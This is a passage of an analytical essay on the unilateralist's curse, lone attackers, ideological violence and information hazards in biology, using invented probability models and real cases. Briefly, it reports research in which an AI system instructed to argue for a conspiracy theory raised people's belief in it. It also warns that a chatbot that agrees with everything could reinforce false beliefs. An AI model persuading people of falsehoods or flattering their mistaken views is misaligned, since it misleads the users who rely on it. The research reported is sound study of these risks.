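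This could happen if mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals and small groups. It might become very easy to do moderate harm, such as destroying one city, or moderately easy to do extreme harm, such as killing billions with a single release of a pathogen. Bostrom argues that somebody would do it in either case.

This assumes, on statistical more than psychological grounds, that people vary so much that for any act, however immoral or self-defeating, a small fraction would choose it. Bostrom's list of motives for this residual includes ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusions and curiosity. The residual is therefore broader than malicious actors. The curious and the extortionists would count as reckless, and extortionists fit awkwardly in the residual, since people who want money usually also want to survive and stay free to spend it.

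Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual group that nobody can deter, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Bostrom offers no data for this estimate, and data would be hard to collect because no one has yet had an easy way to destroy a city.

Bostrom considers changing people's motives unpromising. He estimates that halving the residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because we don't know how many such people a future technology would require. Killing 15% of humanity would take about 1,200 people if each could kill a million, but only two if each could kill a billion. Bostrom treats each order of magnitude in this range of possibilities as roughly equally likely. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number required lies between the old size and the new one. That interval is about 10%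 of a scale that covers three orders of magnitude, and 5% of one that covers six.

Deterrence doesn't solve the problem either. Bostrom considers it inadequate for sufficiently destructive technologies "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught", because some people would accept the punishment and the damage would already be done. This leaves preventive policing, in which states watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. Bostrom pairs it with stronger global governance, mainly to deal with dangers from states. Global governance presumably matters for lone actors too, since one country that failed to police them could endanger the rest.

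Bostrom allows one exception, for when a dangerous technology is new and perhaps only specialists in a certain type of laboratory can use it. Screening applicants for those jobs more closely could then reduce the risk for a few years, though it would keep dangerous people away from the technology without changing what they want.

Most of the criticism has been about the policing, which Bostrom illustrates with a society where everyone wears a device that continuously uploads video and sound for software to check. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, see the hypothesis as the most dramatic sign yet of where an uncritical embrace of security thinking may lead. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, points out that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis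 seriously but suspects there are other solutions. Bostrom's paper says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance, on the grounds that they are already well known, and leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

In *Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2025) objects to treating the residual as a fixed list of people. Its members change, and he asks instead what makes someone join. He argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them, an effect the paper names after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, mass surveillance could create a vicious circle, because creeping totalitarianism would radicalise more people and so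 increase the danger that the surveillance was meant to contain. Deradicalisation could shrink the residual and buy time, even if some members remained.

The objection to a fixed list seems right, and Bostrom's estimate for halving the residual doesn't account for policies that might enlarge the residual. The claim about totalitarianism is much weaker, since its main case study is a character in a novel. Ćirković calls for more research on that claim and accepts that something like Bostrom's system might be necessary if we are unlucky enough.

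### Both kinds of actor at once

A society has to deal with well-meaning and malicious people at the same time, often without knowing which are which. The numbers in the following example are invented, not estimates of real risks.

Suppose an act has a V* of −3. N = 1,000 well-meaning people could carry it out, and each acts on any estimate above a threshold T, which is zero to begin with. M = 5 malicious people also want to carry it out, and each has a probability q = 10% of succeeding. The harm fails to happen only if every well-meaning person holds back and every attacker fails. If all of these events are independent, the probability of the harm is:

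P = 1 − F(T − V*)^N × (1 − q)^M

With no remedy, F(3)^1,000 is 0.259 and 0.9^5 is 0.590. Their product is 0.153, so P is 85%. If the well-meaning people act only on estimates above 2, the first factor becomes F(5)^1,000, or 0.9997. This almost eliminates the risk from them, but P is still 41%, nearly all of it from the five attackers. If instead a safeguard cuts each attacker's chance of success to 2%, the second factor rises to 0.904 and P is 77%. With both measures, P is 10%.

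The results change a good deal with the number of people of each type.

| Well-meaning people | Malicious people | No remedy | Well-meaning act only above 2 | Attackers' chance cut to 2% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 85% | 41% | 77% | 10% |
| 100 | 5 | 48% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5 | over 99.9% | 41% | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 77% | 10% | 75% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 91% | 64% |

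With these numbers, one attacker adds about as much risk as 78 well-meaning people. The higher threshold does more good than the safeguard only if there are more than about 63 well-meaning people for each attacker. Where both groups are large, neither measure achieves much alone.

The balance also depends heavily on how harmful the act is. At a V* of −4, the thousand well-meaning people together have only a 3% chance of causing the harm, while the attackers' chance stays at 41% if the act is no harder to carry out. At a V* of −2, at least one of the thousand is almost certain to go ahead. These differences depend on the extreme tail of the bell curve, which real errors may not follow closely, so the exact ratios deserve little weight.

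AI affects the attackers' part of the formula mainly through q. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes what an assisted user can do as a function of the user's capability, the AI system's capability and any outside access they have. The user supplies the harmful goal, so a system that follows instructions more faithfully might raise q.

### Can anyone talk them out of it, or frighten them?

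The malicious actor in the model goes ahead whenever he expects his action to cause harm, which makes him more single-minded than many real people who want to hurt others. Some of them waver, lose interest or fear prison. If enough of them do, persuasion and punishment might achieve more than Bostrom allows.

There is good evidence that most extremists stop short of mass violence. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why does radicalization usually not lead to terrorist violence*, a summary of a multi-year study, reports that the vast majority of people who radicalise never become involved in terrorist attacks. *Why Radicalization Fails* (Simi and Windisch, 2020) uses in-depth life-history interviews to describe five barriers to mass-casualty violence. Extremists may think mass killing would be counter-productive, prefer interpersonal violence, shift their attention or become less available,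 get caught up in conflicts within their organisation, or have moral qualms.

Two of these barriers leave room for persuasion, though of a different kind from estimate correction. People who think mass killing would be counter-productive are judging its effect on their cause, and they might go ahead if somebody convinced them it would help. People with moral qualms already know that the victims would die, and they hold back because part of them does not want that. An appeal to conscience may therefore sway them even though a better forecast would not. Simi and Windisch suggest that programmes to counter violent extremism could use their findings. Interviews like these can show why people say they held back, but not how many would otherwise have attacked.

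The model can include fear of punishment as a term, k, so that a malicious person acts only on estimates below −k. At a V* of −3, a k of 2 lowers the chance of acting to 84%, and a k of 4 lowers it to 16%. Punishment can therefore deter someone who fears it. But the law cannot keep raising k to match the harm, because its harshest penalties are life in prison or death. At a V* of −6, the chance of acting is still 98% with a k of 4.

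For people who expect to die, k may be close to zero. *A Systematic Review Comparing the Pre-event Behaviours of Suicide by Mass Violence* reports that 40.5% of mass shooters between 2000 and 2019 attempted suicide after the attack. The threat of prison probably meant little to many of them. This doesn't show that punishment fails in general, because the figure leaves out anyone whom the threat of prison stopped from attacking.

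The research gives more support to noticing plans early and stepping in. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* compared 149 averted plots with 80 completed attacks. About 19% of the averted plots involved an accomplice, against 4% of the completed ones. Plotters also let warnings slip much more often in the averted cases. The paper reports figures of 82.4% and 17.6%. These appear to be shares of all the cases with a warning, since they add up to 100% and fit the paper's test statistic only on that reading. If so, about 60% of averted plots and 24% of completed attacks involved a warning. Some of this difference is to be expected because people can more easily stop a plot they have heard about, which is also why warnings are useful.

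Someone working alone avoids the risk that an accomplice might talk or back out, but lone actors still give warning signs. *Understanding the role of grievance and fixation in lone actor violence* treats grievance and fixation as common to such attackers, whatever their ideology, and argues that identifying what leads up to the violence gives others a chance to intervene.

Dissuasion lowers M in the formula, which can greatly reduce the risk when attackers are few. Dissuading four of the five would reduce the risk about as much as cutting everyone's chance of success to 2%. The gain shrinks as the number of attackers grows. If 8,000 people each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, a successful attack would be almost certain, and dissuading half of them would lower its probability only to about 98%. Bostrom's pessimism therefore seems better suited to a technology that anybody can use than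 to one few people have mastered.

Early intervention also misses people who keep their plans to themselves. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, a study of the 2018 shooting in Pittsburgh, notes how secretly the attacker prepared. It recommends teams of professionals from policing, mental health and other fields who meet regularly to assess possible threats. These teams should make completely unforeseen attacks less common, but the study also calls for physical security at likely targets in case nobody identifies an attacker before the assault begins.

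## People who do harm in the belief that they are helping

Some people who kill think they are doing good. Suppose a third person, an environmentalist, has the virologist's virus. He believes that humanity is destroying the living world and that the Earth would be better off with far fewer people. He reads the forecast of two million deaths, believes it and releases the virus. He shares the virologist's wish to do good and the malicious man's knowledge that people will die.

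Other facts could still change his mind. For example, he would leave the virus in its freezer if he learned that the deaths would not help wildlife.

### Three sources of sincere harm

A sincere person can do harm because they have a fact wrong. The virologist thinks the virus is safe, and a colleague with better data could correct her. The environmentalist may have his facts right, but he values the survival of other species more than two million human lives.

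Harm can also come from a closed group that filters evidence. For example, a group might believe that a vaccine factory is secretly making a plague, and burn it down with the night shift inside. The members' values may be fairly ordinary, since most people would want such a factory stopped if it existed. They have checked the claim with one another many times, but they all got it from the same few posts, so each check made them more confident without testing the claim.

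We can tell these sources apart by asking whether the person would stop if they came to believe the truth. The virologist and the arsonists would stop, but the environmentalist would not. The virologist's colleagues could correct her, but the arsonists' colleagues share their mistake, so the correction would have to come from someone else.

In real cases, mistaken beliefs and unusual values mix. A closed group can change what its members value as well as what they believe, and people with unusual values often look for others who share them.

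### A value term in the model

In the original model of the unilateralist's curse, a person acts if their estimate of the act's value, V* + d, is above zero. To describe the environmentalist, we can add a term b for the extra value he sees in the act, beyond what it contributes to the common good. We can also let him require a margin of safety, the threshold T. He then acts if:

V* + b + d > T

The value term plays the same role in this formula as private gain does for a reckless actor. However, a belief about what is right is much harder to counteract than a private gain, which a fine can cancel.

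Suppose, with invented numbers, that an act has a V* of −3, a person has a b of +4, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 1. With noisy information and no threshold, he acts if d is above −1, which happens 84% of the time. With perfect information, d is zero, so the act is worth +1 to him and he is certain to go ahead. If his information is noisy but he accepts a threshold of 2, he acts only if d is above +1, which happens 16% of the time.

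The table repeats the calculation for other values of b.

| Value term b | Noisy information | Perfect information | Noisy information, threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0% | under 0.001% |
| +1 | 2% | 0% | 0.003% |
| +2 | 16% | 0% | 0.1% |
| +4 | 84% | 100% | 16% |
| +6 | 99.9% | 100% | 84% |

Better information stops people whose b is below 3, but confirms the decision to act for people whose b is above 3. So the facts can stop someone even if their values are somewhat unusual. Information also works well with a threshold. A person with a b of +4 and perfect information values the act at only +1, so with a threshold of 2 they never act.

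Pooling estimates shrinks d but does not change b. If five people who all have a b of +4 act on the average of their estimates, the chance of going ahead rises from 84% for one person to 99% for the group. The environmentalist also goes ahead 99% of the time if he pools his data with four people who have ordinary values, because he still adds his own b to the better estimate of V*.

A vote in that mixed group would almost certainly stop him, since each of the other four has only about a 1 in 700 chance of favouring the act. The chance of a majority in favour is about 1 in 100,000. But the vote would stop him only if he abided by it, and to do that he would have to accept the group's authority on a question where he thinks its values are wrong.

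The members of the closed circle all share an error, c. If they have ordinary values and c is +4, each acts 84% of the time, and pooling within the circle raises this to 99%. They look exactly like people with unusual values until they receive good evidence from outside and believe it. Then c disappears and their chance of acting falls to zero.

### Whether the curse covers moral disagreement

The formal result assumes that everyone shares one utility function, so people disagree only about facts. Popular explanations of the unilateralist's curse sometimes drop this assumption and include differing moral judgments among its causes. For example, four companies might each be able to release a powerful AI system. All four agree that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone and would otherwise make life far better. Three hold back because extinction would also prevent all future generations.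 The fourth counts only people alive today, decides that the odds are good, and releases the system.

The more companies there are, the more likely it is that at least one has values that favour release, so the danger grows with the number of companies, much as it does in the original model. Suppose 100 people could each carry out an act with a V* of −3. If they differ only in their errors about the facts, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 13%. If their values also vary, with b spread around zero as widely as the errors are, the chance rises to 82%. Giving everyone perfect information would bring it back down to 13% but no lower, because their values would still differ.

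The popular version is therefore right that moral disagreement makes harmful acts more frequent. It is less convincing if it proposes the same remedy, because the fourth company learns only about the three cautious companies' values and nothing new about the danger.

One reply is that moral judgments can be mistaken too. If three thoughtful groups care a great deal about future generations and a fourth does not, the fourth might wonder what it has missed. On this view, b is partly an error, and a person should discount it for the same reason as any other optimistic estimate. That seems reasonable to apply to one's own judgments in a seminar, but it requires people to doubt their values at the moment when they want to act on them.

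The 2013 working paper by Bostrom and colleagues claims, more modestly, that people with many different moral theories could accept its deference norms. Someone who thinks right acts are those that follow the best general rules could treat the norms as real moral principles. Others could treat them as guidelines that help people serve the common good. Both readings still need some agreement about what the common good is. The environmentalist might see a vote among humans as one more case of humans favouring themselves.

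The formula describes how far a person's values are from everyone else's, so a large b doesn't prove that the person is wrong. Somebody has to judge what an act really contributes to the common good, and whole societies have judged badly. Most people in a slaveholding society would have thought an abolitionist had a very large b.

### Deferring to the wrong group

The mafia bosses in the working paper would defer to one another if they sincerely believed that their cartel served the common good. A boss with doubts would ask the others what they thought, find that most disagreed with him, and stay in the cartel.

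The boss in this story does everything the virologist should do. He notices that others disagree, accepts that he may be wrong and leaves the decision to the group. His restraint does harm because everyone he defers to shares the same distorted view. In the numerical example, five people who each have a b of +4 approve the harmful act by majority vote 97% of the time.

The result of a vote therefore depends heavily on who belongs to the group. A wider vote that included the cartel's victims would have a very different result. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that outsiders may lack relevant information, and that giving it to them may be impossible or undesirable. They suggest that the people able to act could instead imagine how informed outsiders would vote. A closed circle would probably do this badly, because its members tend to think that anyone who knew what they know would agree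 with them.

### Moral conviction and refusal to defer

Psychologists use the term moral conviction for an attitude grounded in a person's basic sense of right and wrong. Two people may oppose a law equally strongly, one because it costs them money and the other because they think it is evil, but only the second has a moral conviction about it. People tend to regard their moral convictions as objectively true and binding on everyone.

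They also seem less willing to leave these matters to an authority. The Association for Psychological Science's *Trust Your Gut?* describes a survey in which Wisneski, Lytle and Skitka asked a nationally representative sample of American adults about the Supreme Court's ruling on physician-assisted suicide. People with stronger moral convictions about assisted suicide trusted the court less to decide the issue. Trust was higher among people who were more religious, so the distrust did not simply reflect religious belief.

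Majorities can also do harm in the belief that they are helping. Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012), in *Opposing torture*, tested whether moral conviction helps people who oppose torture to resist a majority that supports it. Those with stronger convictions resisted more, although social pressure in a group discussion could still change some people's stated opinions.

The trait that makes someone hard to talk out of an attack also helps them resist pressure to torture, and most of us would be glad that they resisted. A campaign to make people generally more deferential could therefore easily backfire.

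The main lesson for the model is that b, the moral value a person sees in an act, and T, the threshold, are probably linked. A threshold of 2 would do a lot of good for someone with a b of +4, but a person who sees that much moral value in an act is less likely than most to accept any threshold. This inference goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the studies measured trust, opinions and conformity among ordinary people, and none involved anyone considering violence.

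### Evidence from outside the circle

Closed circles should be easier to correct than unusual values, if good evidence can reach the people inside them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested something close to this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that particular evidence with some participants over three rounds of conversation, and talked with the others about something unrelated.

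The conversations lowered people's belief in their chosen theory by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Roughly a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the scale, leaning towards disbelief. The effect was surprisingly large because many psychologists had thought that conspiracy theories met emotional needs that facts could not affect.

Later experiments by overlapping teams found similar effects. The conversations still worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The facts seemed to be the main reason they worked, since an AI system told to persuade without evidence had little success. These results support the idea that many believers have simply not met good counterarguments.

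In a more worrying follow-up, researchers instructed an AI system to argue for a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. It raised belief in the theory about as effectively as arguing against the theory lowered it. A later conversation that corrected the falsehoods reversed the effect. A chatbot that agrees with everything could therefore reinforce the beliefs of someone who spends hours with it, much as a closed group of people would.

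Even the encouraging results suggest only a modest effect when the error is large. If a conversation removed a fifth of a shared error of +4, the chance of acting in the earlier example would fall from 84% to 58%. This comparison is loose because points on a belief scale can't be converted into units of c. The participants had also agreed to join a study and discuss their beliefs, which a person planning an attack might refuse to do.

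### Torres's types and aims

In work on dangerous agents, Torres looks at people who would reject the common good as most of us understand it. In the 2016 paper, Torres imagines a world full of "doomsday buttons" and asks who would press one. To cause human extinction on purpose, an agent must be willing to die and want everybody else to die. This rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and go on living in it.

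Five types of actor remain as possible causes of a deliberate catastrophe, whether extinction or the permanent ruin of civilization: superintelligent AI, idiosyncratic actors, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Ecoterrorists and religious terrorists will usually be motivated by ideology. Torres quotes James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010 and described children as future "catastrophic pollution". Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilized everyone on Earth.

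The idiosyncratic type is more mixed. Marvin Heemeyer, a welder in Colorado, had fought his town for years over zoning and fines. In 2004 he armoured a bulldozer and knocked down one building after another before shooting himself. He said that God had asked him to do it. Someone who read only that statement would call him a religious extremist, though the town's records suggest a man with a grudge. Attackers have good reasons to present a grievance as a duty, to themselves as well as to others, so their statements are weak evidence of sincerity.

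In a later reassessment, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) separates what such agents want to bring about from why they want it. The four possible aims are to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilization, trigger global violence or an apocalyptic war, and cause human extinction. Torres considers these aims largely independent of motives, so we cannot tell which of the four someone wants just from knowing that they act for the sake of nature.

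This separation is useful for choosing a remedy, though Torres does not use it that way in the typology. A person who wants to start an apocalyptic war usually expects something good to follow, and that prediction could be false. Someone who wants extinction for its own sake makes fewer predictions that evidence could refute, and their error, if we call it that, is almost entirely in b.

### What might have stopped past attackers

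Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 in what *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) calls a one-man war against technology. According to Torres, he wanted to dismantle technological civilization and did not seek deaths for their own sake. He did not expect his bombs to bring it down. His values look like the main problem, since he would have accepted an enormous loss of life and comfort for a return to wild nature. Some of his premises were factual claims that a critic could have disputed, such as the claim that nobody could reform the industrial system. But he lived alone in a cabin and recognised no group that might have overruled him. The FBI caught him after his brother recognised the ideas and phrasing in his published manifesto.

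Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, was too large to be a lone actor, but it illustrates the closed circle better than any single attacker could. Its members expected a third world war that only people with great karma or the group's protection would survive. In 1995 they released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 12 people and making as many as 5,000 ill. Torres interprets the attack as an attempt to set off the apocalypse. Other accounts put more weight on the cult's wish to disrupt an expected police raid, so its leaders may also have had an ordinary selfish motive.

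Contact with relatives, former members and other outsiders might have helped followers who believed the prophecy. Deference within the group could only make things worse, because the followers were already deferring to the leader who wanted the attack.

The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill, are harder to classify because doubts remain about who sent them and why. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army laboratory. It believed that he feared for his failing vaccine programme and hoped an attack would show the country how much it needed the programme. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the FBI's account. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

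If the FBI was right, the attacker's motive can be read in two ways. He would be a reckless actor if he wanted to save his career, and an ideologically motivated one if he sincerely thought the country had to be frightened into protecting itself. Warning him about the dangers of anthrax would not have stopped him in either case. Evidence that the programme would continue might have removed the first motive, and evidence that the country was already preparing well might have removed the second. An expectation of deference would have done little to restrain someone who already worked under an institution's rules and was willing to break them.

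The motive for the May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, is much clearer. The bomber, a 25-year-old man, killed himself, injured several other people and destroyed the clinic building. The US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* attributes the attack to his belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist. It also reports that he used an AI chat application while preparing. According to ASIS International, the FBI interpreted his writings to mean that he believed having children only exposes more people to suffering and death.

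This is close to a pure case of b. He could have agreed with the clinic's doctors about every medical fact and still thought their work was wrong. The threat of prison does little to deter a man who dies in his own attack. The remaining factual question was whether bombing one clinic would serve his cause. Its stored embryos survived, other clinics stayed open, and many people who share his doubts about having children reject violence. An argument based on such facts would have challenged his choice of means without disputing his values.

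A closed circle also seems to have played some part. According to the Kyabram Free Press, the bomber and the man whom prosecutors accused of supplying him with materials met in online forums for anti-natalists, people who think it wrong to have children. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) describes court papers suggesting that the alleged supplier had posted in such a forum for nearly a decade. But his relatives told investigators that he had made similar statements since high school. If so, he did not get his values from the forum, and closing it would probably not have removed them. The forum may have mattered more because it brought the two men together.

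### Attacks in the name of preventing catastrophe

In April 2026 somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. According to an FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), the man was carrying a document with a section about "our impending extinction" from AI. Its author wrote that he had to lead by example to show that he was "fully sincere".

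He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was receiving treatment. He also may not have been a lone actor. Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reports that police looked for a young woman who had called his hotel on his behalf and might have helped him.

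If we take the document at face value, its author differs from the Palm Springs bomber in that almost everyone shares his stated goal of preventing human extinction. He may have placed less weight than most people do on the rule against killing, which would be a difference in values. But much of the disagreement is over factual questions about how likely AI is to cause extinction and, above all, whether killing an executive would make extinction less likely. A large company can replace its chief executive, and an attack may discredit everyone who shares the attacker's fears.

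This makes the case resemble the unilateralist's curse quite closely. Many people worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, and almost any of them could throw a firebomb, but nearly all have decided against it. Because they share the attacker's goal, their restraint is evidence that violence would not help. A person who reasoned well about being the rare exception would have strong reason to stop.

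Psychosis would change this analysis, because a person in that state may be unable to weigh such evidence. In the model, more data can reduce an error, but it may not change a delusion. If the defence is right, medical treatment would have been a better remedy than any argument about AI.

Other attacks on technology were motivated by different beliefs. Lubrano describes a November 2025 arson attack on a data centre site in Meudon, France. The perpetrators accused the operator of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide. In early 2026, an attack on power cables in Berlin cut off electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network, claimed responsibility and said it was protecting the Earth and its inhabitants from the fossil fuel industry and power-hungry data centres. Days before the San Francisco attack, someone fired 13 bullets at the home of an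 Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that the two American cases remain unproven allegations and do not establish a unified movement.

An essay from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point draws on Lubrano's three categories of grievance against technology: material grievances about lost jobs and inequality, ontological grievances about the loss of meaning and human identity, and existential grievances about threats to humanity, nature or civilization. These grievances call for different responses. A government can compensate people who lose their jobs, and scientists can examine a forecast of extinction. Neither money nor a better forecast resolves the complaint of someone who thinks that machines make life meaningless, because that complaint is mostly about values.

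Lubrano warns against treating every critic of technology as an extremist, partly because this would seem to confirm the extremists' claims about surveillance and control. He recommends that companies and governments talk to the critics. The model gives another reason to do so. Someone who thinks AI companies are about to cause human extinction will not defer to them, and perhaps not to a government that lets them operate. But he might listen to people who share his fear and reject violence, if they can still speak openly and he still trusts them.

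## How well-meaning disclosure equips malicious actors

In the examples so far, each lone actor has carried out the harmful act in person. The virologist could also cause two million deaths without releasing anything, by publishing her method to help other laboratories make the weakened virus safer. Most of her readers try to do that, but the man who wants people to die also reads the paper and follows the method. The disaster requires both her misjudgment about the effects of publishing and his intent to kill.

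Her method is an information hazard, which means true information whose spread can cause harm or enable others to cause it.

### A risk in two stages

Suppose that N well-meaning people, the holders, all know the method. Each publishes it if their estimate of the value of publishing is above a threshold T. V* is now the true value of publishing, which counts both the good that most readers do with the method and the harm that a few do. The probability that at least one holder discloses it is:

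D = 1 − F(T − V*)^N

Once the method is public, M malicious people each have a probability q of misusing it successfully. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is:

A = 1 − (1 − q)^M

If nobody can do the harm without the method, both things have to happen, so the probability of the harm is:

P = D × A

In another example with invented numbers, five people hold information whose disclosure has a true value (V*) of −1, and five malicious people each have a 10% chance (q) of using it to cause harm if it is disclosed. If each holder decides alone, the chance of disclosure (D) is 58%. The chance that at least one malicious person then uses the information (A) is 41%, so the overall chance of harm (P) is 24%. If the holders follow a deference norm and abide by a majority vote, D falls to 3% and P to about 1%.

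The attackers do worse even though they have not agreed to anything and are as keen to kill as before. Each would still succeed 10% of the time with the method, but they seldom get it. This qualifies the earlier finding that deference fails on malicious actors, which assumed that the attackers already had what they needed. A deference norm can do a great deal to stop an attacker who is waiting for someone else to explain how to make a virus, though it does nothing to stop one who already has it.

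| Rule among the holders | Each attacker succeeds 10% of the time | Each attacker succeeds 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 24% | 6% |
| Majority vote | 1.3% | 0.3% |

When well-meaning and malicious people could each do the harm separately, removing one group's risk left the other's in place. Here an attack requires both stages, so cutting either D or A to a tenth cuts P to a tenth.

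A norm against publishing dangerous information works only if everyone who has the information follows it. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of breaking the norm, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with five holders and 63% with 100. And if one of the holders is malicious, he can use the information even if nobody publishes it.

A vote also works badly if the voters never think about misuse. In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) surveyed 127 life scientists at a prestigious American university. Of those asked about the release of information that others could misuse, 93% agreed at least slightly that considering this risk was unofficially their responsibility. Yet only 7% had received training on it, and non-faculty respondents most often said they had never considered it in their own lab's work. Only 33 people answered the questions on this risk,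 and most participants worked with fairly low-risk organisms, so many may have had little to worry about.

If scientists with more dangerous results have the same habit, their errors will lean towards publication instead of being random, as the model assumes. Suppose the V* of −1 is the sum of +1 from good uses and −2 from misuse, and none of the scientists considers misuse. Their estimates then centre on +1, and a majority vote approves publication 97% of the time.

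### When someone would find out anyway

The formula so far gives secrecy too much credit, because attackers can sometimes discover things for themselves. Let R be the probability that somebody does the harm even if every holder keeps quiet. Then:

P = D × A + (1 − D) × R

If each of the five attackers has an 8% chance of succeeding without the publication, R is 34%, and the majority vote now lowers P only from 38% to 34%. If publication helps defenders enough, A can be smaller than R, and holders who keep quiet then make the harm more likely. The effect of publication depends on the difference between A and R, and most disputes about openness are ultimately about how large that difference is or whether it is positive.

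Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that the risk of publicising an easily discovered fact depends partly on who the attackers are. A few highly sophisticated attackers probably know the fact already, so sharing it mostly helps everybody else. But if the attackers are many and unskilled, most of them may never discover it on their own, and publicising it can be risky.

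A holder's choice matters only if everyone else holds back, and in that case it is false to argue that holding back is pointless because somebody else will publish soon. If all the holders accept this argument, they all publish and D is 100%. The argument is better when the other discoverers are malicious, because they don't need to publish and may already be using the information.

### Mousepox, bird flu and botulinum toxin

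Lewis and colleagues examine three disputes in biology, including one over mousepox, a relative of smallpox. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that they had made an unexpectedly dangerous version of the virus. Critics feared that someone would apply the idea to smallpox. The Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it would do.

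That reasoning holds for well-meaning people, because a warning protects the next virologist from the same mistake. But the warning also reaches people who would make the change on purpose, so publishing it can increase the risk from malice even as it reduces the risk from error. Some experts still thought the mousepox paper did more good than harm, because it prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

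The second dispute began in 2011, when two research groups studied whether H5N1, a bird flu that has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections, could become contagious among mammals. An American advisory board recommended against publishing the papers. A moratorium on such research followed, and governments, the World Health Organization and professional societies held many meetings. Opponents of publication said the details would make it much easier for a malicious person to create a damaging strain. Supporters said people monitoring wild viruses needed to know what to look for. Lewis and colleagues suggest treating nature as one of the "bad actors", since secrecy would help the natural virus as publication would help deliberate misusers. They consider the arguments largely unresolved.

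In the third case, the harm probably came from secrecy. Researchers announced in 2013 that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence for that reason. This severely limited the number of groups that could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the earlier findings about how new the toxin was and how well existing antitoxins worked against it. Two years of wider access might have shown much sooner that the toxin was less of a threat than it had seemed.

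Lewis and colleagues recommend judging how much a piece of information would help good and bad actors, then disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. For the toxin, the worst case they see is a new weapon of terror that would be hard to use on a large scale, so faster assessment and treatment might justify at least limited disclosure. For mousepox, the worst case is a vaccine-resistant smallpox that threatens civilization, so the reasons for publishing need to be much stronger. They also count uncertainty as a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it.

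In the formula, this means multiplying the difference between A and R by the number of lives at stake and comparing the result with the good the information would do. No one can do this precisely. The toxin case shows that even the experts who know a result best can misjudge its danger, and that their secrecy can keep others from noticing the mistake.

The exercise also has to come early. Lewis and colleagues point out that arguing publicly over whether to publish something dangerous draws attention to it, and that attackers can learn from the argument which methods experts fear. They say that American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start its own bioweapons programme.

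### One well-meaning scientist

In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) makes a point close to the first stage of the formula when he writes that "it takes just one well-meaning scientist to irretrievably release a technological information hazard". His example is a group that recreated horsepox, another relative of smallpox, and published its methods. Nobody disputes that the work was physically harmless, and Esvelt allows that the benefits may have justified it. Specialists already knew that such things were possible, but most other people did not until news articles spelled out what the work implied.

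Esvelt blames the order in which scientists share their work. They keep their plans secret for fear that a rival will get there first, then publish everything. The early secrecy deprives them of advice while they could still change the experiment. He wants experts to review plans in advance, openly in lower-risk fields and confidentially where the plan itself is dangerous. Before describing a way to spread engineered genes through wild populations, he and his co-workers followed a version of this process by consulting experts from several fields, who agreed that the method would be difficult to misuse.

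This is the remedy of talking before acting. It has a further advantage for disclosure because reviewers can suggest a safer way to get the same benefit, which gives researchers an option besides publishing or staying silent. Esvelt thinks the horsepox group could have reported how well its vaccine candidate worked without mentioning where the virus came from.

Esvelt also worries about disclosures too small to argue over. Many links to a dangerous paper that is already public can make its details easy for anyone to find, even though each link seems almost harmless. He left citations out of one paragraph of his own article for this reason.

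### The PHP leak of October 2026

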